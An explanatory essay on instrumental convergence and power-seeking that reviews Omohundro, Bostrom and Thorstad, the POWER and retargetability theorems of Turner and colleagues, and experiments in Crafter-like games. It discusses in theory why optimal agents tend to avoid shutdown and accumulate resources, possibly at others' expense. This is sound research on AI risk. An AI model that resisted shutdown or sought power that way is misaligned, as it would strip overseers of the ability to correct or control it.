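# Do trained agents seek power in open-ended environments?

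## What are instrumental convergence and power-seeking, and why test them in open-ended worlds?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with widely different final goals share some instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach something else. The claim comes from philosophical and technical writing about advanced artificial intelligence, where the usual examples of shared instrumental goals are survival and resources, but a simple computer game can also illustrate it.

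*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a survival game for research on learning agents. The player needs food, water and sleep, and lives in a two-dimensional world of grassland, forest, lakes, mountains and caves. Suppose one agent's goal is to find a diamond, and another's is to close itself into a stone shelter before nightfall, when more zombies appear. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which the player makes from wood, coal and iron near a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and digging stone requires a wood pickaxe, which the player can make only at a table. The shelter-builder needs stone too, so it also needs the wood, the table and the wood pickaxe. Both agents would therefore do well to play the opening of the game in almost the same way, and both need to avoid starving. The overlap has limits, because an agent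 whose only goal is to drink from a lake needs to stay alive but has no use for wood.

Power-seeking means choosing actions that lead to states from which the agent could reach more goals. For example, a Crafter player with a pickaxe and a stock of stone can build a furnace or wall off a cave, which an empty-handed player cannot yet do. Power in this sense depends on what an agent can do in its world, so even a player alone on a map can have a lot of it or very little. Power over other agents, meaning control of what they can do, is a narrower notion and needs separate evidence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that many if not all of the proposed convergent goals fall under power-seeking, because an agent keeps at least some power to pursue its goals until it dies, and resources and information add to that power.

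### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the idea its first well-known statement in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The drives include self-improvement, protection of the system's own goals, self-protection, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources. In a talk on the paper, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, which is a very bad outcome by its own measure, so it will act to prevent this even if nobody has given it a wish to live. The argument for resources is similar, because more space, time, energy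 and matter allow an agent to do better at almost any goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into an explicit thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody has a drive to do it.

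Two of Bostrom's qualifications are important for experiments with games. First, more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what would help them, so Bostrom mainly discusses hypothetical agents that reason far better than any human. Agents in today's survival games are nowhere near that capable. Second, Bostrom grants that an agent with no easy way to acquire resources may often find that acquiring them isn't worth the effort. A Crafter player is in this position, because collecting each piece of wood takes time, during which its food and water run down. The thesis therefore gives no general reason to expect hoarding in such a game.

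### Useful, learned, or pursued to excess

In that sentence, Bostrom infers what agents will do from what would help them. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to conflating the two. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes three claims. The first is that some things would help with a wide range of goals, the second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things, and the third concerns how far agents would go in pursuing them. For trained agents, each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

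A means is useful if it serves many goals. This depends on the world and the range of goals, so it can be true even if no agent exists. For example, we can tell from Crafter's rules alone that wood is useful both for building a stone shelter and for collecting a diamond.

Learned use is the claim that training teaches agents to employ the means. This claim can be false even when the means are useful. Hafner trained several agents for a million steps each. One of them, which used an algorithm called Rainbow, collected wood in 74.9 percent of its training episodes but made a wood pickaxe in only 4.8 percent and never collected iron. Wood was as useful to this agent as to any other player, but the agent had mostly not learned what to do with it.

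Excess is the claim that agents pursue the means beyond what their task needs, as when an agent needs four stones to build a shelter but digs up forty. Bostrom describes how this could happen even with a very modest goal. An agent assigned to make 32 paperclips could make them, then keep spending resources on recounting them, as long as it had nothing better to do and the recounting had no relevant downside. Excess is also the hardest of the claims to establish, because gathering extra stones may be prudent in a world where stones could run short or a skeleton could be nearby.

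Thorstad targets a much stronger claim than excess in this sense, namely that many agents would pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad compares power to money, which is useful for many of a person's goals, but most people won't rob a bank to get it because they care about other things too. No survival game can test for such extreme power-seeking, but one can test usefulness, learned use and, with some care, a mild form of excess.

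### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the worlds used to train such agents, divides the setting into an environment and a task.

The environment consists of states, actions and a transition function. A state is the complete condition of the world at one moment. In Crafter, this includes the contents of a 64 by 64 grid, the creatures, the time of day, and the player's inventory and health. An action is something the agent can do in one step. Crafter has 17 actions, including moving, sleeping, placing a stone and making a pickaxe. Trying to make a pickaxe without the materials has no effect. The transition function, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It uses probabilities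 because cows and zombies move at random.

The task adds a reward function, a starting point, a discount factor and a rule for when an episode, or single play-through, ends. The reward function assigns the numbers that training is meant to increase. Crafter's standard reward function gives 1 point the first time in an episode that the player unlocks each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. It also subtracts 0.1 for each health point lost and adds 0.1 for each one regained. An episode ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps.

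The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Training aims to increase the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now. Suppose a sapling planted today yields fruit worth 1 point in 500 steps. With γ = 0.99 that point is worth less than 0.01 today, and the agent has little reason to garden. With γ = 0.999 it is worth about 0.61. Whether an agent does well to invest in tools and supplies can therefore depend on a number that the experimenter picks.

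A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A Crafter policy might include "if a zombie is adjacent, strike it", but this behavior is learned rather than written by hand. Training adjusts the network so that its choices bring in more reward. The trained agent does not necessarily aim at what the reward function measures. For example, an agent that earned reward in training by cutting trees might keep cutting them after that stops earning reward.

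A Markov decision process (MDP) models a world as states, actions and transition probabilities, where what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. If two Crafter games are in exactly the same state, how the players got there makes no difference to what can happen next. The agent, however, does not see the full state, a condition called partial observability. It sees only the 9-by-7 area of the map centered on itself, which is 63 of 4,096 cells, or about 1.5 percent, and at night this view becomes restricted and noisy. An agent that has left a lake behind must remember where the lake is or search for water again.

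In these terms, a state is useful if the best policies keep passing through it when the reward function changes but the states, actions and transition probabilities stay fixed. The closest experimental counterpart is a goal-conditioned agent, which trains on many goals and receives one of them as an input at the start of each episode. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on 136 goals, ranging from holding one piece of wood to holding nine diamonds, in a reimplementation of Crafter.

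Such a set-up also avoids confusing instrumental behavior with behavior that is rewarded directly. Crafter's standard reward function rewards collecting wood, so an agent trained on it may collect wood only for that reward. Many experiments in Minecraft, a commercial game with a similar progression of tools, have the same problem. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), the task is to make an iron pickaxe, but only 30 of the 140 available points are for the pickaxe. The other 110 are for steps along the way, starting with 1 point for each of the first four logs.

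### Open-ended game worlds

In a procedurally generated world, an algorithm generates the map and its contents anew for each episode from a number called a seed. Crafter's generator uses smooth random noise to lay out lakes, grassland and mountains, then scatters trees through the forests and skeletons through the caves. Training can still be restricted to a limited number of maps. The Minecraft agents in the experiment just described trained on 1,614 seeds.

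An open-ended environment has many possible goals, no single end point, and skills that build on one another. Researchers apply the label loosely. Some games called open-ended have a final victory, and most experiments use a fixed list of achievements or goals. The important features for instrumental convergence are that the goals are varied and that the harder ones require things the agent could also use for other purposes.

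Five such worlds recur in this research. Crafter is the smallest. Craftax (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) extends it to nine floors of caves and dungeons, with 65 achievements and 19 kinds of creature. It reshuffles the effects of its potions every episode, so the player has to find out each time which one heals. *Craftax* also introduced Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of the original Crafter that runs about 250 times faster. Minecraft is three-dimensional and effectively endless, and its players dig up and rebuild the terrain. NetHack is a text-based dungeon game in which the player descends through around fifty floors to retrieve an amulet, and people typically need years of practice to win it. DeepMind's XLand varies the games as well as the maps, and can represent a huge range of three-dimensional games with different goals.

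### Why these worlds are a harder test than a small grid

Much of the theory of power-seeking concerns ideal agents in small worlds that they can see in full, so a grid of a few dozen cells is the natural place to test it. On a fixed grid, though, an agent can succeed by memorising a string of moves, such as "six steps left, then strike", that reaches one particular tree. Hafner raises this problem about Atari games, which are nearly deterministic. When the map changes every episode, memorised moves stop working, and the agent can gather wood only if it has learned to find trees wherever they are. Gathering wood on new maps is therefore much better evidence that the agent has learned a general means than gathering it on a fixed grid.

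Agents in these worlds must also act to survive. A Crafter player that does nothing will run out of water. In many earlier test environments, as Hafner points out, the player can often stay alive by doing nothing, so survival there is little evidence of what an agent has learned.

Skills also depend on earlier skills. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) gives an example from Crafter, where a player near a table with wood and stone can make a stone pickaxe, which it needs to collect iron. Training can stall at such a point, as it did for one of the goal-conditioned methods that Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested in Craftax-Classic. After a billion steps, the agent made a stone pickaxe on 91 percent of attempts when that was its goal, and reached a spot beside iron ore on about 95 percent. But its success rate was 0.00 when the goal was to hold a piece of iron,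 because it had not learned to do the two tasks in sequence.

A billion steps can be enough to do well at this game. In 2024, Matthews and colleagues trained an agent on Craftax-Classic for that many steps with PPO, a common algorithm, and it averaged 90 percent of the highest possible reward. That agent had one task instead of 136 and was rewarded for intermediate progress. These differences probably explain much of the gap, although the algorithms also differ.

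The remaining difficulty is finding the best policy to compare agents against. A computer can work it out exactly on a small grid, but nobody can compute it for a game like Crafter. Even if each of Crafter's 4,096 cells could hold only grass or a tree, there would be 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible maps, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Researchers have to study the policies that training produces, and in the larger games these fall well short of the best. *CODE-SHARP* (February 2026) reports that, as far as its authors knew, no algorithm trained on Craftax had reached any level beyond the first four.

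Trained agents may fail to pursue something instrumentally useful because they lack the skill to benefit from it, as happened in an early version of Craftax. A capable player with almost any ambitious goal would enter the game's dungeons, because they lead to most of what the game has to offer. But the agents in training were weak fighters and usually died soon after descending, so they learned to stay out. The reward function gave 1 point for every achievement, regardless of difficulty, and agents explored below ground only after Matthews and colleagues raised the reward for harder achievements to as much as 8 points each. An agent that ignores a resource may therefore have no use for it, or may be too poorly trained to benefit from it, and it is often impossible to tell which from its behaviour alone.

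## What do the theorems prove about ideal agents?

An ideal agent follows an optimal policy, one that earns the highest expected discounted reward. It never ignores a useful tool for lack of skill, so its behaviour depends only on its world and its reward function. Instrumental convergence then becomes a mathematical question about how many reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The best-known answer is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The early results assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. The 2021 conference version dropped that assumption and counted rearrangements of rewards instead. A very small world can illustrate both approaches.

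### Two doors and the POWER formula

Suppose an agent starts in a state with two doors. The left door leads to an end state, L, which the agent can never leave. The right door leads to a hub, from which the agent must move to one of three other end states, A, B or C. A reward function assigns a number to each of the six states, and the agent receives that number for every step it spends there.

Turner and colleagues follow a view from philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it with this formula:

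POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state whose power we want to know, and γ is the discount factor. R is a reward function drawn at random, and R(s) is the reward it assigns to s. V*(s, γ) is the optimal value, the discounted total reward that the best policy for R earns from s onwards, including R(s). E is the average over all the reward functions that might be drawn, which we take after the agent has acted optimally for each one.

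The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already at s and cannot change that reward. A reward of 1 at every later step has a discounted total of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into a weighted average per step, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards do.

Now let each state's reward be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. At L the agent has no choices left and collects R(L) forever, so L's POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. At the hub the agent can pick the best of three draws. The chance that n draws all fall below x is xⁿ, so the expected best of n draws is n/(n + 1), and the hub's POWER is 3/4. Each extra option adds less than the one before, and a hub with ten end states would have a POWER of about 0.91.

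One action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has at least as much POWER, averaged over any randomness in where the agent lands. By this definition, going right seeks more POWER than going left. The definition only compares actions, so it doesn't divide agents into those that seek power and those that don't. An agent can also gain POWER and then give it up. If it goes right and then enters A, its POWER drops from 3/4 to 1/2 because it has used its options to get what it wanted. Turner's *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), a blog post on the paper, compares this to consumers earning money in order to spend it.

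This limits what we can learn from the theory about excess. If we changed the rules so that the agent could stay in the hub forever, staying would preserve its access to A, B and C. But for a patient agent, staying would be optimal only if the hub had the highest reward of the five states beyond the start, which happens one time in five. So it is usually optimal to keep options open at first, but not indefinitely.

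### How often going right is optimal

When γ is close to 1, the single step in the hub hardly matters, and the agent should head for whichever end state has the highest reward. All four are equally likely to have it, and three are behind the right door, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. For a given reward function, the left door can still be best despite the hub's higher POWER.

This 3/4 is a share of reward functions, while the hub's POWER of 3/4 is an average best reward. The two are equal because the rewards are uniformly distributed. With another continuous distribution, the average best reward would change, but the share would still be 3/4.

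Turner applies the same reasoning to tic-tac-toe, assigning random rewards to the final boards instead of rewarding wins. In one position, five of the six available moves end the game at once, and the sixth leads to five other final boards. For an agent that cares enough about the future, the sixth move is optimal half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time.

A lower discount factor weakens the effect. In the two-door world, the agent's weighted average reward is R(L) if it goes left. If it goes right, it is (1 − γ) times the hub's reward plus γ times the best of A, B and C. Because R(L) is uniform between 0 and 1, its chance of falling below any value v in that range is simply v. The probability that right is optimal therefore equals the expected reward on the right:

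(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

The probability is 50 percent for an agent that cares only about the next step, 62.5 percent at γ = 0.5, and about 75 percent at γ = 0.99. It falls as the choice gets further away. If the agent had to pass through k states with random rewards before choosing among A, B and C, the probability would be 1/2 + γᵏ/4. With a hundred such states, that is 59 percent at γ = 0.99 and 73 percent at γ = 0.999.

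Optimal agents do not tend to seek POWER in every environment, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. In a small world they constructed, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The higher-POWER state gives access to everything the agent could settle on from the other state, and more. Yet with uniform rewards and γ at its limit of 1, the move towards it is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions. Any theorem linking optimal behaviour to POWER therefore needs conditions on the structure of the world.

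### What "most reward functions" means

The calculation so far treats all states alike, but real goals may not. If an agent only ever wants what is behind the left door, going left is always optimal, and L has more POWER than the hub for that set of goals. A sceptic could therefore say the result merely reflects the choice of distribution over goals.

Turner and colleagues answer this by rearranging rewards. They take any reward function, keep its list of numbers, and consider every way of assigning those numbers to the states. The resulting set of reward functions is the orbit of the original. For example, take a reward function that gives 1 to L and 0 to A, B and C, or (1,0,0,0) for short. Leaving the start and the hub at 0, the arrangements are:

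| L | A | B | C | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | left |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | right |

Right is better in three cases and left in one. The full definition also moves rewards onto the start and the hub. Right is better when the 1 is on the hub, because the agent collects it on the way through, and the doors are equally good when the 1 is on the start. This brings the total to four cases for right, one for left and one tie.

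"Most reward functions favour right over left" then means that, in every orbit, at least as many arrangements make right strictly better as make left strictly better. A single orbit where more arrangements favour left would make the claim false, but an even split is enough to satisfy it. The same definition covers uncertainty about the agent's goal if we rearrange a whole probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single function.

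*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives conditions for a stronger majority, in which at least n arrangements favor one side for each one that favors the other. Its example is a simplified Pac-Man game that can end with Pac-Man being killed by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. There are six ways to arrange the values 10, 5 and 0 among these three outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and surviving to eat the cherry or the apple is best in the other four.

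### The symmetry behind the proof

The proof pairs each reward function that favours left with a different one that favours right. For example, if a corridor is added behind the left door, the agent passes through one state on either side before reaching an end state. Swapping the corridor's reward with the hub's, and L's reward with A's, then turns any reward function for which left is strictly better into one for which right is strictly better.

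Before the swap, going left through the corridor to L was better than going right through the hub to A, B or C. The swap exchanges the corridor's reward with the hub's and L's reward with A's, so going right to A is now strictly better than going left to L. The agent can still choose B or C if one of those is better than A. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so the left-favouring arrangements in an orbit can't outnumber the right-favouring ones. The argument works for every discount factor.

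The theorem requires the options on the right to contain a copy of the options on the left. More exactly, some way of swapping states in pairs must turn every course of action on the left into one on the right, with the same timing. Turner and colleagues express a course of action as a discounted count of the agent's visits to each state, and they compare the sets of counts possible through each door. They also require that no other action at the start lets the agent reach either region.

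The original two-door world, which has no corridor, fails this condition because the agent reaches L one step sooner than it could reach A. Suppose γ = 1/2 and the six states have rewards 31, 30, 28, 24, 16 and 0, in some order. From the first step onwards, going left is worth twice L's reward, and going right is worth the hub's reward plus the best of A, B and C. Going left is better in 396 of the 720 possible arrangements, and going right is better in the other 324. An impatient agent can lose more from a low reward in the hub than it gains from the extra choices.

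Turner and colleagues have another theorem for worlds like this, about agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future (γ = 1). Rewards on the way don't affect this average, so the theorem compares only the long-run outcomes, which are the states or loops where the agent can spend the rest of time. Swapping L with A is now enough to find a copy of the left side within the right, so most reward functions favour going right.

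Many more worlds meet this looser condition, but the conclusion is also narrower. If an action leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1, it still does when γ is close enough to 1, because POWER changes smoothly with γ. Turner and colleagues leave to future work how far the claim about which actions are optimal also holds for γ close to 1. The theorem also predicts where agents end up but not every step they take to get there.

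Having more options on one side does not support the argument if the agent can reach them without choosing that side. Turner notes that most people traveling to a random point on Earth would start by driving to the nearest airport, but someone with a private jet that could take off from anywhere would have no reason to. The exact copy that the argument requires may also be missing when randomness affects parts of the environment differently. Whether the game worlds used in experiments come close enough to containing such a copy is a separate question.

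### Why shutdown counts as a state with few options

Many models represent shutdown as an end state, meaning that an agent that is switched off stays off and its actions no longer make any difference. If the agent could instead reach a thousand other end states, and all rewards come from the same continuous distribution, the probability that shutdown is the best outcome for a patient agent is only 1 in 1,001.

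Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, agents that maximise average reward tend not to settle in any particular state when they could settle in others. This doesn't depend on shutdown being bad, since it applies equally to settling in the middle of a room. But a robot can cross the middle of a room and move on, whereas it can't leave shutdown, so for most reward functions it does best to avoid shutdown altogether.

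The paper's example from a real game is Pac-Man, with the usual maze and ghosts but without the usual score. If the player runs into a ghost, the game stays on a game-over screen that shows the final position. Dying now leads to one such screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes within reach, including later deaths that end on different screens. For most reward functions, a patient player should therefore avoid the nearest ghost.

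Thorstad uses a thought experiment to show that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of the network of states outside it, and by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Either offering agents Dreamland would make them safe, or a sensible agent would regard its many states as roughly equivalent.

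Thorstad has some sympathy with the latter answer, but that answer undermines the original argument, which relied on counting states as separate possible goals. The theorem still holds, because it concerns only the model it describes. The objection shows that a count of end states is informative only if the agent's possible goals distinguish between them. Tools and materials in a game meet this condition more easily than counted sheep, because they change what a player can do next.

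### The conjecture about resources

In their discussion, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They call this an extrapolation and offer no proof. Their model contains only one agent. It treats anyone else as part of the transition function, and the formula measures only the one agent's POWER. Turner and colleagues add that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

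Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could close off options for an agent, for instance by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. The conjecture is much more plausible in a world where two agents need the same iron, but that is because the iron is scarce.

The model also doesn't represent resources explicitly. In a review posted under Turner's article, John Wentworth pointed out that a plain MDP treats the whole world as a single object without parts, which makes it hard to describe resources or competition for them. Wentworth gave the example of a real-time strategy game, where units and buildings come and go but a player's long-term options depend mostly on a few resource counts, so players with quite different aims would compete for those resources. Turner agreed with the criticism.

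*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) builds resources into its model. The universe is divided into regions. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can consume or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region but could find a "cheap lunch" there, meaning a plan that replaces the resources it uses and produces extra, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any extra resources, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region it is indifferent to. The same holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the region matters less to it than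 what it stands to gain elsewhere. In a toy version, the agent can burn a bit of information to gain a unit of energy, and use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If it values 1s everywhere except in one region, and there are enough 0s to convert elsewhere, it burns all the bits in that region or all but one.

This comes closer to Omohundro's claim about resources than the POWER theorems do, but much of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious. In their model, extra resources never do harm, and the agent acts in all regions at once, so gathering in one place takes no time away from another, as it would for a Crafter player.

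### What the results assume

The theorems of Turner and colleagues assume a finite MDP, full observability, an optimal policy, and no structure in the distribution of goals.

A finite MDP has a finite number of states and actions. This restriction matters little for a game on a fixed grid, even one with a very large number of states, but more for worlds without a clear boundary.

Full observability means the agent always sees the complete state. The optimal agent in the theorems also acts as though it knows how the world works. In the two-door example, it knows before it moves that the right door leads to three end states and how much reward each offers. An agent that sees only two closed doors has no such reason to go right.

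The goals lack structure because every rearrangement of the rewards gets equal weight. Designers do not choose goals that way. As Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A goal such as "hold a diamond" gives the same reward to a huge number of similar states. Most rearrangements would scatter those rewards over unrelated states, and nobody would train an agent on such a goal.

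Thorstad further argues that although most rearrangements of a shutdown-seeking agent's values would make it avoid shutdown, this is little evidence about how the agent behaves unless it could easily have had those other values. For example, someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values swapped. The argument is persuasive whenever we know something about how an agent got its goals. The theorems are most useful when we know very little about that, or when an experimenter has deliberately trained agents on a wide variety of goals.

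A similar result holds without some of these assumptions. Tarsney replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree and lets the agent have any utility function over final outcomes, so its goal no longer needs to be a discounted sum of rewards. He still assumes that a randomly generated goal is as likely as any rearrangement of it. He finds that power, defined in several ways, is a convergent instrumental goal. He also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options, so in many situations the agent's choice depends on its final goal, and knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict it. Knowing this is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

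The assumption that an agent follows an optimal policy is the hardest to reconcile with real agents. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some policy has you buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you therefore have the power to win. An optimal policy can rely on actions that no learner would ever discover. Later work, including Turner and Tadepalli's, extends the results to other ways of making decisions. In 2023 Turner added a note to the 2019 post, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His reason was that the post presents an unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning. The theorems assume an agent that already maximises its reward function, which training does not guarantee.

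## Do the theorems extend to agents that are trained rather than optimal?

Training rarely produces an optimal policy, so a theorem about optimal policies can't by itself predict what a trained agent will do. Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter, such as a reward function, and call it retargetable if changing the parameter can change which outcome it chooses. A training algorithm counts as a decision procedure because it turns a reward function into a policy, which then brings about some outcome. Retargetability is a property of the training process rather than of the resulting policies that might seek power.

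### Retargetability and the counting argument

In the simplified Pac-Man game, the outcomes are death by ghost, a cherry and an apple. Let θ be a list of values for these outcomes. Write p(ghost | θ) for the probability that a procedure with parameter θ brings about death, and p(fruit | θ) for the probability that it ends with the cherry or the apple. The procedure is n-retargetable from ghost to fruit if, for every θ, there are n ways of rearranging values that meet three conditions:

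1. Applied to any version of θ that makes the ghost more likely than fruit, each rearrangement produces a version that makes fruit more likely than the ghost.
2. The rearranged values are ones that the procedure could be given.
3. Two different rearrangements never turn ghost-favouring versions into the same fruit-favouring version.

These conditions are enough for a tendency towards fruit. If k versions of θ favour the ghost, each of the n rearrangements turns them into k different versions that favour fruit. These n groups do not overlap, so at least n × k versions favour fruit.

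Suppose an agent chooses whichever of the ghost, the cherry and the apple has the highest value, and the values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to them in any order. The agent chooses the ghost in two of the six arrangements. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's turns these into the two arrangements in which it chooses the cherry, and swapping the ghost's value with the apple's turns them into the two in which it chooses the apple, so the agent is 2-retargetable.

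This argument doesn't require the agent to choose well. Turner and Tadepalli also consider satisficing, in which an agent picks at random among the options that are good enough. Suppose "good enough" means a value of at least 3. If the ghost is worth 0, only the fruits qualify, so the agent always ends with a fruit. If the ghost is worth 5 or 10, the ghost and one of the fruits qualify, and the agent picks each with probability one half. The table shows how many of the six arrangements favour each side under this rule and several others.

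| Decision rule | Fruit more likely | Ghost more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest value | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick the lowest value | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick at random among values of 3 or more | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pick at random, ignoring values | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pick the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The satisficer's tendency towards fruit is stronger than the maximiser's in that it never favours the ghost, but weaker in that it favours fruit in only two arrangements. Averaged over all six arrangements, both end with fruit two thirds of the time. Their choices follow the values when we move them between outcomes, so each of the three outcomes gets an equal share, and two of the three are fruit. Only the stubborn rule in the last row lacks this tendency, because changing the values doesn't affect its choice.

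Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of the theorems for every rule that chooses between options solely by their expected utility. If the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n arrangements favour the larger set for each one that favours the smaller. This covers agents that try only a few options and take the best, and agents that usually prefer higher-utility options.

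All these rules choose among outcomes that the agent already knows how to bring about. For a learning agent, finding those outcomes is most of the difficulty. Picking a random outcome is very different from taking random actions. A Pac-Man player that presses random buttons will probably die early, however many outcomes it could reach by surviving.

### The argument from Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli examine learning in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is known to be hard for learning agents because rewards are rare.

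They begin with the first move alone. The player has five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. A simple learner tries actions for T trials, usually taking the one it currently rates highest and taking a different one with probability ε. Afterwards, it always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. The probability that it ends up with the best action is at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ

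With ε = 0.1, this guarantees success at least 92 percent of the time after 100 trials, but only 22 percent after ten. Turner and Tadepalli prove that after 100 trials the learner is 4-retargetable from the ladder to the other actions. If it has learned to climb down the ladder, swapping the rewards for climbing down and jumping will teach it to jump instead.

A tendency over single actions can conflict with a tendency over final outcomes. Suppose the player dies unless it climbs down the ladder. Four of the five actions are now fatal, so if we can retarget the decision procedure only between first moves, the player will usually die. If we can retarget it between final outcomes, the player will usually survive, because most of those outcomes lie beyond the ladder. The argument about power-seeking requires a procedure that we can retarget between final outcomes.

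Turner and Tadepalli therefore assign a reward to every screen the player could see at step 1,000. Leaving the first room makes far more screens possible, with different rooms, scores and inventories. Suppose 1,000 screens were possible without leaving and a million only by leaving. For every arrangement of the rewards that kept an ideal maximiser in the room, at least 1,000 would make it leave.

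However, nobody would train an agent on a separate reward for each screen. More realistically, the final reward would be a fixed amount for each item in the player's inventory, which leaves only four numbers to rearrange. A player that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. If the item values are positive, the rearrangements for which an ideal maximiser leaves outnumber those for which it stays by at least three to one. The tendency to leave therefore persists when the goals have a sensible structure, but the guaranteed majority is much smaller.

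For trained agents, whether the result holds depends on the algorithm. DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of these item rewards. It never finds the sword, so raising the sword's value doesn't change what it does, and DQN therefore isn't retargetable away from the room.

Turner and Tadepalli next consider an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and reach a sword. If it trains an agent to stay with the key, they reason, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values will then train an agent to get the sword, because the algorithm can learn either task. A perfect maximiser would always leave, since it could finish with both items, but the argument allows for learners that end up with only one. They expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising places and explores onwards from them, to be even more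 retargetable. They support these claims by reasoning about the algorithms and don't report training runs with swapped item values.

### What training has to be like

The argument requires training to respond to the swapped reward, which means the agent must come across the newly rewarded outcome and the algorithm must be able to teach it to get there reliably. A swap may meet these requirements easily in one direction but not in the other. In Montezuma's Revenge, any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay at the start if that is the only behavior rewarded, but most algorithms available in 2022 would learn nothing useful if the only reward were moved to the end of the game.

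Crafter has the same asymmetry. Hafner's Rainbow agent usually collected wood but never collected iron. Although iron opens up more of the game than wood does, rewarding iron instead of wood would probably not have taught the agent to mine iron, because it had no iron-mining behaviour for the reward to strengthen.

The set of reward functions also matters. If every outcome has zero reward, rearranging the rewards changes nothing, so no rearrangement can retarget an agent that stays in the first room out of habit. Turner and Tadepalli exclude this case for their learners. An experimenter who would only ever reward agents for staying near the start would also rule out the swaps that the majority depends on. Turner and Tadepalli also say that they don't currently see how to apply the theorem to worlds with infinitely many states that the agent only partly observes.

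The counting step is sound, but much of the conclusion about trained agents depends on the retargetability condition. To check that condition for a real algorithm, a researcher must find out whether agents trained on swapped rewards leave the room. The theorem therefore doesn't replace the experiment, but it reduces the amount of testing, because a known symmetry can extend a result from the rewards tested to many others.

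Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, since people value an algorithm that can learn many different tasks. They predict that sufficiently capable training will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world, and say that agents aren't dangerous at present because they can't learn such complex behaviour. This prediction goes well beyond the proofs and also depends on how training on a reward function affects an agent's goals.

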